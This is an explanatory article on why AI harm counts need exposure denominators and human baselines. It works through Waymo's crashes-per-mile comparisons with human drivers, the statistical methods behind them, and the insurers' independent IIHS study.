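# Crashes per mile and the missing exposure denominator for AI harms

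## What a harm rate is made of

A harm rate is the number of harmful events in an activity divided by the amount of that activity. In road safety, police and companies count crashes, government agencies estimate how far people drove, and analysts divide the first by the second to get crashes per million miles. This rate lets them compare a small fleet with a large one, one year with the next, and driverless cars with human drivers. AI also screens job applicants, answers medical questions, generates video and writes software. Growing catalogues record the harm it does in this work, but hardly anyone measures how many chances it had to do harm, or how often people doing the same work cause the same harm.

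The numerator of a harm rate is the number of harmful events. Exposure is the amount of activity in which a harm could have occurred, such as miles driven, loan decisions or chatbot conversations. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The denominator includes only the exposure that somebody has measured. Every job application that software rejects is exposure, but it enters a denominator only if the employer or the software vendor logs it and lets someone else see the log.

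The human baseline is the harm rate of people doing the same work under comparable conditions. The rate ratio is the AI system's harm rate divided by the human baseline. If a program makes 3 harmful errors per 10,000 letters it drafts and clerks make 6, the rate ratio is 0.5. Any value below 1 means the system causes fewer harms per unit of exposure than people do. The ratio has no units, so it doesn't show how common the harms are. It would also be 0.5 if the program made 3 harmful errors per 10 letters and clerks made 6.

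### Counts without a denominator

Most public counts of AI harm come from AI incident databases, which draw mainly on news coverage. McGregor (2026), who founded the best known of them, the AI Incident Database, recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he started work on it in late 2018 with aviation as his model, an industry that systematically collects its failures to learn from them. Contributors send in articles, and human editors check whether each describes "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" involving an AI system, the definition given in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger catalogue, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, in which language models automatically sort clusters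 of news stories. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also listed 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to harm. The totals depend heavily on editing. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened and merged the records of these two catalogues and a third, up to September 2026, and ended with 9,001 distinct incidents, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed.

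The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. A count cannot show how much of the rise comes from the spread of AI, yet readers easily take such figures as a measure of danger. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, cited a 50% yearly rise in incident reports between 2022 and 2024 to support the statement that the technology's potential to cause harm "has become clearer", though he also mentioned the spread of AI.

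Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, calls this the denominator problem. In his April essay, *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026), he asks what it would mean if reported AI harms doubled in a year. Systems might be failing more often, people might be reporting more of the failures, detection might have improved, or deployment might have doubled. Each explanation calls for a different policy, but the count would be the same. He gives the example of hiring, where nearly every Fortune 500 company uses software to track applicants, yet nobody knows how many individual decisions AI shapes, because employers need not disclose them and vendors do not publish volumes. He calls autonomous vehicles "the one AI domain where the denominator problem largely does not exist", since mandatory reporting makes both the crashes and the miles visible.

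Santoro's argument needs one amendment, because a denominator accounts for growth in use but does not distinguish better reporting and detection from worse behaviour. Making that distinction requires another quantity.

### Three factors behind every count

Mengesha and colleagues split a raw count of incidents into three factors, and so do Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The factors multiply:

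reported events = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting share

The reporting share is the fraction of real events that reach the record, and harm per unit of exposure is real events divided by exposure. Multiplying exposure by these two terms gives the number of reported events, so the equation holds by arithmetic alone. It assumes that one record stands for one event, which is only roughly true. The OECD monitor can split an incident into several entries when articles appear more than four days apart, and a single entry in the AI Incident Database can cover hundreds of victims.

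Suppose people use a service 1 million times in its first year, and the databases record 100 harmful events. In its second year, people use it 4 million times and the databases record 200. The number of reported harms doubled, but the reported rate fell from 100 to 50 per million uses.

Whether the service became safer depends on the reporting share, which nobody in the example has measured. The table uses the example's figures for reports and use, and assumes that 10% of real events were reported in the first year.

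| Reporting share, year 1 to year 2 | Real events | Real events per million uses | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 1,000 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 250 | falls to a quarter |
| 10% to 10% | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 to 500 | halves |
| 10% to 5% | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 1,000 | does not change |
| 10% to 2.5% | 1,000 to 8,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 | doubles |

The share affects the trend only if it changes. A constant share of 1% would give the same halving as a constant share of 50%. Mengesha and colleagues trust comparisons over time more than absolute figures because a constant bias cancels out. The row with the constant share also shows that a rate and a total measure different things, since each use became half as dangerous while twice as many people were harmed.

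The share of AI harms that reach a database could halve in a year if slightly fewer cases passed each stage of reporting. Mengesha and colleagues describe these stages as a series of filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm and must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive and reach a person who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and find that it fits the definition. If each of these six filters passes 70% of cases, about 12% get through, but if each passes 60%, under 5% do. A small drop in every pass rate can therefore make harms appear to fall when they are rising, and a small increase can do the reverse.

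Companies are in the best position to fill in the missing events, but McGregor points out that a written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, so the firms that understand a failure best are the most reluctant to document it. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. This is not the share of all incidents that get reported, because the comparison covered only incidents already in a database. That share also differs between kinds of harm. Incident records are more likely to include sudden, legally visible events than slow ones, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children.

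Driving is a rare case where real data show the factors separately, because California requires companies that test autonomous cars to report both collisions and miles. Abraham and colleagues found that between December 2020 and November 2024 the monthly number of incidents stayed almost flat while the number per million autonomous miles drifted down. They interpret this as a falling rate masked by growing deployment. The evidence for the fall is weak (p = 0.274, so a trend of that size could easily arise by chance), but the data don't suggest that the cars were getting worse. They also compared the AI Incident Database's autonomous-vehicle entries with the state's collision reports for each month from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state had as many as 22, and the two series barely moved together (a correlation of 0.12, where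 1 would be perfect). Part of the mismatch arises because the database also includes crashes outside California. Still, the news-based count was a poor guide to the official one, even in the AI domain with the best records.

### What a comparison with people needs

Claiming that an AI system is safer than people means comparing two harm rates, and any weakness that can affect one rate can affect both. A fair comparison needs a countable event, a unit of exposure that fits both sides, a baseline matched on tasks and conditions, equal reporting, events independent enough for statistical methods to work, and enough time for harms to appear. Driving comes closer to meeting these conditions than other uses of AI, because crashes can be counted and miles measure exposure for both people and machines.

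An event is countable if two people working from the same facts would arrive at the same number. Many AI harms are not countable in this way. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm had no obvious end, since some children went into foster care. An editor could record the affair as one incident or as one incident per family. Either choice is defensible, but a comparison between AI and human harms is invalid if one is counted by affair and the other by family, or if one count includes near misses and the other only injuries.

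Choosing the unit of exposure is similarly difficult, because different units give different rates for the same harms. Santoro lists three plausible units for healthcare alone. Mengesha and colleagues suggest making the choice explicit by writing down a single question before counting harms: among these people or systems, exposed in this way, how many of these events occur in this period?

Poor matching can distort a comparison more than any other mistake, even when every number is correct. In a hypothetical example, an insurer's software settles simple claims and passes difficult ones to staff. The software makes mistakes on 2% of its claims. Staff make mistakes on 1% of simple claims and 10% of difficult ones, and they handle equal numbers of each, so their overall error rate is 5.5%. Compared with that average, the software has a rate ratio of 0.36 and looks almost three times as safe.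 But on simple claims, the only kind it handles, its error rate is twice that of staff, a rate ratio of 2.

Equal reporting matters more when comparing an AI system with people than in a comparison over time, because there is seldom reason to expect the reporting biases to cancel. The observed rate ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by the AI system's reporting share and divided by the human one. Suppose the records show 30 harms per million tasks for the AI system and 60 for people, a ratio of 0.5. If 20% of the AI system's harms and 60% of the human ones are recorded, the true rates are 150 and 100 per million, so the AI system causes harm at 1.5 times the human rate. The records can just as easily overstate the AI system's relative danger, if journalists pursue every machine failure and ignore routine human ones.

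A count of events is more informative when the events are independent. Chance then typically moves the count by about its square root, so a count of 100 varies by about 10, or a tenth of its size, and a count of 4 by about 2, or half. This rule fails when the events share a cause. Paeth and colleagues note that a widely available translation system can fail many people in the same way. A hundred reports of one such fault carry little more information about how often faults arise than a single report does. People also make shared mistakes, for instance after bad training, but their errors tend to be more independent because they aren't copies of one another.

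Two delays can make a harm rate look too low. The first is latency: some harms appear long after the exposure that caused them, and a rate calculated too early will miss them. Epidemiologists deal with part of this by counting time as well as people. According to the public-health teaching site HealthKnowledge, the denominator of an incidence rate is the sum of the time that each person remained under observation and at risk, so a patient who drops out after three months adds only three months. The second delay is between the harm and the record. Abraham and colleagues put it at 170 days on average for autonomous vehicles in the AI Incident Database, so the most recent half-year will tend to look safer than it was. Both delays affect a new AI system's rate when it is compared with decades of human records.

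A comparison that met all these conditions would show that the rates differ, but not why. Santoro points out that in medicine, a well-measured rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision cannot show whether the AI caused them, since some of those patients would have fared badly anyway. Determining whether it did requires a controlled comparison with care that used no AI.

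## How crashes per mile are measured and compared with human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. By early October it had reported another 186 for 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The company also put many more cars on the county's roads in that time, so interpreting the counts requires a denominator and a human baseline. Waymo publishes both in a comparison on its Safety Impact Hub web page, which it updates every quarter. Waymo notes there that the calculation requires only four counts: crashes and miles for its own cars, and crashes and miles for human drivers. Most of the work is making sure that both pairs cover the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road.

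### Miles

Waymo's cars record their position, so the company knows where and how far they drove. For each city it publishes its rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. The crash reports that companies send to the federal regulator don't include mileage, so outside researchers depend on Waymo's figures too. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring automated cars, interpolates between Waymo's running mileage totals to match the period of the crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026; ADS stands for automated driving system) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it doesn't need mileage. That method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

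Vehicle miles travelled (VMT) by human drivers are estimated from traffic counts, because nobody logs them directly. State highway agencies place counters on road segments, some permanently and many for only a day or two. They adjust the short counts for season and day of the week to get an average number of vehicles per day, then multiply by the segment's length and by 365. A half-mile stretch that carries 20,000 vehicles a day contributes 3.65 million VMT a year. The states send their results to the federal Highway Performance Monitoring System, from which Waymo takes the human mileage for each part of a city. The estimates are weakest on small side streets, where agencies count least. They are also annual averages, with no information about who was driving or at what hour.

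### Crashes

The human crash counts come from state databases of police reports. US police grade each person's injuries on the five-step KABCO scale, where K means killed, A means an incapacitating injury, B and C mean lesser injuries, and O means no injury. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in it, including people outside its car, such as a pedestrian the car hit.

A crash between two cars can count as one event or two, and the choice can nearly double a crash rate. In 2022, US police reported 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over 3.2 trillion vehicle miles traveled. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers, and explains why with an example. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles. If a robotaxi travels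 100 miles and hits a car from outside its fleet, that is one crash in 100 fleet miles. The robotaxi appears twice as dangerous, although every driver in the example had one crash per 100 miles. Official summaries usually list crashes, not crashed vehicles, so it is easy to make this mistake when comparing a fleet's crashes per mile with a published national rate.

Data on Waymo's crashes come from the Standing General Order (SGO), under which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Its reporting threshold is far lower than that for a police report. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reported, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, and no reliable figure exists for how often human drivers have crashes this minor. To compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, Waymo therefore has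 to sort its SGO reports into categories that police records also contain.

Waymo first discards cases that police data would not count, such as those where its car touched nothing or was parked in a legal space. It then counts a crash as "any injury reported" if the report alleges an injury of any severity. For "serious injury or worse," it requests the police report and uses the officer's grade, because the human figure also uses officers' grades. If the police report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks that outcome as unknown.

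Classifying some crashes still requires judgement. In the release notes for its data, Waymo (2025) describes a crash in which a minibike rider fell off and the riderless bike then slid into a Waymo. The collision with the car injured nobody, and the SGO report listed no injuries. Waymo counted it as an injury crash anyway, because police databases would include an injury from the same sequence of events. It also added four older crashes in which someone had alleged an injury of unknown severity. Two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, prompted some of the changes in that release. They were able to do so because Waymo lists the report number and classification of every case.

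A change in reporting rules can also make a comparison impossible. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many crashes with no injuries and under $1,000 of damage, such as when another car lightly bumps a robotaxi. It still requires reports of such minor crashes when the automated car struck something or crashed alone. No database of human drivers' crashes uses this rule, so Waymo dropped its comparison of all property-damage crashes. Crashes with injuries or airbag deployments must still be reported.

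### Adjusting the human benchmark

The human benchmark is the human crash rate, adjusted to better match the driving Waymo does. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano says the benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets in counties where Waymo operates at scale.

Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven few miles on them. Including them in the human benchmark would distort it, since freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. If people in a county drive 60 million miles on streets, with 4 injury crashes per million miles, and 40 million on freeways, with 1 per million, their combined rate is 2.8 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet that keeps to the streets and crashes as often as people do there would have a rate of 4 and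 look 43% worse than human drivers.

The next adjustment is for crashes that are not reported to the police. A 2023 study for NHTSA by Blincoe and colleagues estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Correcting for this means dividing the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo does not correct its own crash rate because, it says, its sensors detect its crashes and the law requires it to report them. It also does not correct the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes. No estimate of under-reporting exists for airbag crashes, and the company thinks the human records probably miss more of them than its own do. If so, those two comparisons understate Waymo's advantage.

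The last adjustment deals with where the cars drive. Ride-hailing trips cluster in dense districts, where people crash more often per mile than they do across the whole county. Using a method by Chen and colleagues (2024), Waymo divides each city into map cells of about half a square mile. For each cell it has the human crashes and the human VMT, which together give a local crash rate, and the miles its own cars drove there. In simplified form the benchmark is then a weighted average:

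benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

In a hypothetical city with two districts, people drive 10 million miles downtown and have 80 injury crashes, a rate of 8 per million miles. In the suburbs they drive 90 million miles and have 180 injury crashes, a rate of 2. The citywide rate is 2.6. If a robotaxi fleet does 60% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the human benchmark weighted by where the fleet drives is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, more than double the citywide rate. Epidemiologists use the same technique, which they call indirect standardisation, to compare death rates between groups with different age profiles.

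The real effect was smaller than in this example. The reweighting Waymo introduced in October 2024 raised the benchmark for injury crashes by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, and the benchmark for airbag crashes by 18%.

Reweighting by place does not account for time of day, because the official VMT figures are annual averages. Waymo's researchers have since partly adjusted for it using traffic data from the company Inrix. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were at least twice the overall average on weekdays and up to six times the average at weekends, depending on the city and crash severity. Robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at those hours than people do. A human population that drove in the same places at the same times would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of the general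 population, depending on severity. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than that benchmark over 127 million miles. The main hub does not yet adjust for time of day.

### From the counts to the 82%

Through March 2026, Waymo reported 220.6 million rider-only miles and 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.91. These rounded rates correspond to about 156 crashes for Waymo and about 863 expected over the same distance at the human rate. Waymo's count is 707 lower, or 18% of the expected number, which gives a rate ratio of 0.18 and the 82% reduction.

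The table breaks the total down by city. The miles, rates and reductions are Waymo's, while the two columns of crashes follow from them.

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 0.57 | 2.03 | 46 | 163 | 72% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 67.1 | 0.70 | 7.25 | 47 | 487 | 90% |
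| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.91 | 2.42 | 47 | 125 | 62% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.70 | 3.35 | 11 | 53 | 79% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.93 | 6.60 | 5 | 35 | 86% |
| All | 220.6 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 156 | 863 | 82% |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 56% of the expected crashes, because its human benchmark is about three times that of Phoenix or Los Angeles. Without San Francisco, the reduction would be 71%. The overall figure of 82% therefore depends partly on where the fleet drives, and it would fall if Waymo moved cars from San Francisco to Los Angeles, even if they drove as well as before. When Waymo (2026) announced these results in June, it quoted Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, who said that the consistency of the results across locations supports the conclusions. The results are consistent in direction across all five cities,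 but the size of the reduction ranges from 62% to 90%.

Most of the reduction would probably remain without the benchmark's two adjustments. Without the under-reporting correction, the benchmark would be about 2.66 and the reduction 73%. In Hub data from 2024, the reweighting raised the benchmark by 29%. If its effect is still about that size, removing it alone would leave a reduction of 77%, and removing both adjustments would leave 66%. The cars would then still have about a third as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. The reduction in airbag deployments was also 82%, and that benchmark contains no under-reporting correction.

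The newest update, published on 24 September 2026, extends the data to the end of June. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 183 crashes, 841 fewer than the 1,024 human drivers would have had, and again a reduction of 82%. The reduction was the same in the March announcement, when Waymo (2026) reported just over 170 million miles. For crashes causing serious injuries or worse, the reduction rose over the three updates from 92% to 94% and then 95%.

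The benchmark fell from 3.91 to 3.77 in three months. It can fall even if people drive no better, because Waymo weights it by its own miles, and a larger share of those miles may come from places where people crash less. San Francisco's benchmark dropped from 7.25 to 6.71 between the two updates, which would happen if Waymo's cars spread from the centre into quieter parts of the Bay Area.

In its post on the September update, Waymo said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. According to a footnote, this assumes at least one injured person in each of the estimated 841 injury crashes avoided. That assumption is safe, but "at least" suggests that 841 is a minimum, when the estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the avoided crashes may also have happened to someone else, since a speeding driver who misses a robotaxi because it braked in time could hit the next car.

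Nearly half of the reduction comes from injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 15 of these, while the benchmark predicted 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169, and these now make up about half of all Waymo's injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, also found the largest total reduction at intersections. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, working independently with a broader set of crashes over about 50 million miles, found a smaller reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

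### How much chance could explain

A fleet that drove the same 220.6 million miles again would not have exactly 156 injury crashes. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k crashes is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

The variance of this distribution equals its mean, which is where the square-root rule for counts comes from.

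A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. Waymo calculates it with the exact Poisson method. The lower limit is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 156 crashes, the limits are about 132 and 182 crashes, or 0.60 and 0.83 per million miles, both far below the human benchmark of 3.91. If the benchmark were known exactly, the reduction in crash rate would be between about 79% and 85%.

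Smaller counts give wider intervals. Between the March and June data, Waymo added 50.7 million miles and about 27 injury crashes, a rate of 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. The interval for 27 crashes runs from about 18 to 39, or from 0.35 to 0.77 per million miles. Because that range includes the earlier rate, the three months of data don't show that the cars got better.

To compare two crash rates, Waymo uses a method that Nelson published in 1970. The method calculates the robotaxis' share of all crashes in both groups. If the two rates were equal, that share should match the robotaxis' share of the combined miles, apart from chance variation. The method puts a confidence interval around the observed share of crashes and converts its ends into rate ratios. Waymo calls a difference statistically significant if the interval for the percentage difference does not include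 zero.

A few hundred million miles of automated driving are enough to compare with the trillions that Americans drive each year, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Waymo showed this by taking an earlier result for airbag crashes (34 crashes in 71.1 million miles, a reduction of 71%) and recalculating the interval with different numbers of miles behind the human benchmark. Once the human side had more than 100 million miles, adding more hardly changed the interval. The result would have been significant even with only 10 million human miles.

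These intervals cover only chance variation in the number of crashes, not uncertainty in the under-reporting correction. Waymo says it cannot easily calculate an interval for that correction because Blincoe and colleagues combined several kinds of source. Under-reporting may also differ between cities, which a single national figure of 32% does not reflect. An error in the correction would shift the whole interval, no matter how many miles the cars drove.

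### What zero events can show

When Waymo's cars have had no crashes of a given type, its tables list a 100% reduction, but how much this shows depends on how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. In Atlanta, the cars had no crashes with serious injuries in 5.4 million miles to March 2026, where human drivers would have been expected to have about 1.2. The Poisson formula gives the probability of zero events as e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number, so an average human driver covering the same distance would have had a 30% chance (e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30) of having none.

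The formula also gives a 95% upper bound on the true rate, which is the rate at which zero events would occur only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λ) equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3. In n independent trials, each with probability p of an event, the expected number of events is np. Setting np equal to 3 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a program drafts 1,000 letters without a harmful error, its true rate of harmful errors could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

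For Atlanta, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/5.4, or 0.56 serious crashes per million miles. The human benchmark there was 0.23, so the data were consistent with the cars having serious crashes at more than twice the human rate. The cars also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, but they drove 67.1 million miles there to June 2026. The upper bound is 0.045 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.15. The absence of serious crashes there is strong evidence that the cars have fewer of them than people, who would have had about ten over the same distance.

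The rule assumes that the trials are independent, so miles driven before a shared software fault first shows itself say little about that fault.

### Deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, to calculate how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. They used a US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. With no deaths, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, twelve and a half years. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before putting them on sale.

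The US rate has changed little since then. NHTSA estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, and its early figures for 2025 were near 1.1. At the 2024 rate, the rule of three requires 3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death. Each death raises the number of miles required. The table shows how many miles it would take for the 95% upper bound on the cars' rate to equal the human rate.

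| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed at 1.2 per 100 million | Miles needed at 1.1 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 250 million | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 395 million | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 525 million | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 646 million | 705 million |

A car that is safer than human drivers could easily fail the strictest version of this test. A car with half the human death rate would be expected to have 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, so its chance of having none is only 22%. Even a car with a death rate 80% below the human rate would have only a 55% chance of having none.

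Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate it to within 20% with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about 96 deaths, since 1.96 divided by the square root of 96 is 0.2. Kalra and Paddock calculated that, at the death rate they used, this would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it covers 250 million miles in little more than a year. Its fleet has passed the distance in the first row and has been involved in fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times lists a San Francisco collision that involved several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person, and an Arizona collision in which a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo. The Waymo cars did not appear to be at fault in either. A third fatal crash, in Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the five cities and the period of the latest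 data. The method counts every crash for both Waymo and human drivers, regardless of who caused it.

If the two earlier crashes are the only fatal ones in the 271.3 million miles, the rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.7. That interval runs from less than a tenth to more than double the US death rate. At 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have 3.3 fatal crashes over the same distance, and they would have a more than one-in-three chance of having two or fewer. Waymo says it does not yet compare fatal crashes separately because it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference.

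The national figure is also the wrong benchmark. It counts people killed, while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes, and it includes freeways, rural roads and heavy trucks. A proper comparison would use the rate at which passenger vehicles are involved in fatal crashes on the surface streets of the same cities, weighted by where the robotaxis drive. Waymo has published such benchmarks and says it will use them once its vehicles have driven enough miles.

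Until then it combines deaths with serious injuries. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026, and Waymo had three. The interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so chance alone cannot plausibly explain the gap, despite the small count. Combining deaths with serious injuries also keeps a car from looking safer just because people who would have been seriously injured died instead.

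The combined result does not establish the death rate, because the mix of fatal and non-fatal crashes could differ between robotaxis and people. To study the question, the company's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method does not require waiting for deaths to accumulate, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is. It also covers only crashes that people had, leaving out any that the software might cause on its own.

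## Where comparisons of automated and human driving are disputed

Waymo's 82% reduction depends on its choices about which crashes to count, which streets to compare and how to correct the human figures. Researchers who choose differently can get a different result from the same miles. They can't calculate a rate for most other companies, which don't publish their miles.

### The insurers' study

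In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with 1,692 crash reports that companies filed under the SGO between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, so they covered only 977 separate incidents. The researchers dropped about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads, a person was driving, or they weren't really crashes (a parking-gate arm coming down on a car, for instance), which left 736.

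Waymo allows for unreported human crashes by raising the human crash rate, whereas Teoh and colleagues lowered the automated count. They read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its sides. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both groups, or 22% of the 736 crashes. Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of the crashes they counted, 64 of them with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's driverless rate was 68% lower.

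The denominator is sound, but the result depends heavily on how the researchers read the crash descriptions. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 the researchers were sure about gives 0.50, 88% below it.

The researchers checked their count by looking for signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had rejected, 42% of the possible cases and 68% of the definite ones. It is reassuring that the share rises with their confidence in the cases, and the researchers took the result to mean that their count was, if anything, too high. But those percentages imply police involvement in about 180 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they counted, so the check doesn't really support that conclusion. Police may also attend a robotaxi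 crash when they would ignore a similar one between two private cars.

The table breaks the result down by city. The city ranges come from applying the exact Poisson method to Waymo's counts, and the overall range comes from the researchers.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
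| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |

The Austin figure of 4% comes from the IIHS press release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), while the paper gives 3%, apparently because of rounding. Both figures are based on only two crashes, too few to be reliable. The overall human rate weights each city by its share of human driving, so Los Angeles gets 41% of the weight but accounts for only 10% of Waymo's miles. Weighting the four human rates by Waymo's miles instead gives about 192 expected crashes and a reduction of 67%, so the choice of weights makes little difference here.

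Two of the three researchers had earlier helped Waymo's staff write a checklist for studies of this kind, and the study used mileage figures from Waymo. It is therefore an outside check on how Waymo counts crashes, but not on how far its cars drove.

### Why San Francisco comes out differently

Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, far above the institute's 35%. Much of the gap exists because the institute's figure also includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, the institute's data show 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and about 1.3 for human drivers, a reduction of 76%.

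Police records also seem to omit many minor crashes in the Bay Area, where injury crashes make up 53% of the human total, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting ($300, against $1,000 in California) explains some of the difference. If many minor Bay Area crashes are also missing from the records, the human rate of 2.40 is too low and the 35% figure understates Waymo's advantage.

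The two human benchmarks also cover different places. The institute used the whole San Francisco urbanised area, including Oakland and other surrounding cities, although Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco during those years. Waymo weights its benchmark by where its cars drive. In the latest update, that benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the institute's 1.3. Correcting the institute's figure for unreported injury crashes would raise it only to about 1.9, so the rest of the gap must come mainly from geography and from differences in the years and vehicles covered.

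Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They argue that the wider region is still a reasonable comparison because people drive all over it, and that narrowing the human mileage to one county would require assumptions of its own.

Even official mileage figures can be doubtful. Between 2023 and 2024, the recorded human miles on these roads rose 29% in the San Francisco area and fell 18% in Phoenix, while crashes hardly changed. The researchers suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. If San Francisco's human mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's crash reduction there in 2024 would have been 46% instead of 31%. In the researchers' tests, such problems did not change the overall conclusion.

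The institute's 76% figure for injury crashes is probably the most reliable one for San Francisco, because it doesn't depend on Waymo's weighting or on the patchy records of minor damage. However, it is based on only five Waymo crashes.

### Miles that companies need not publish

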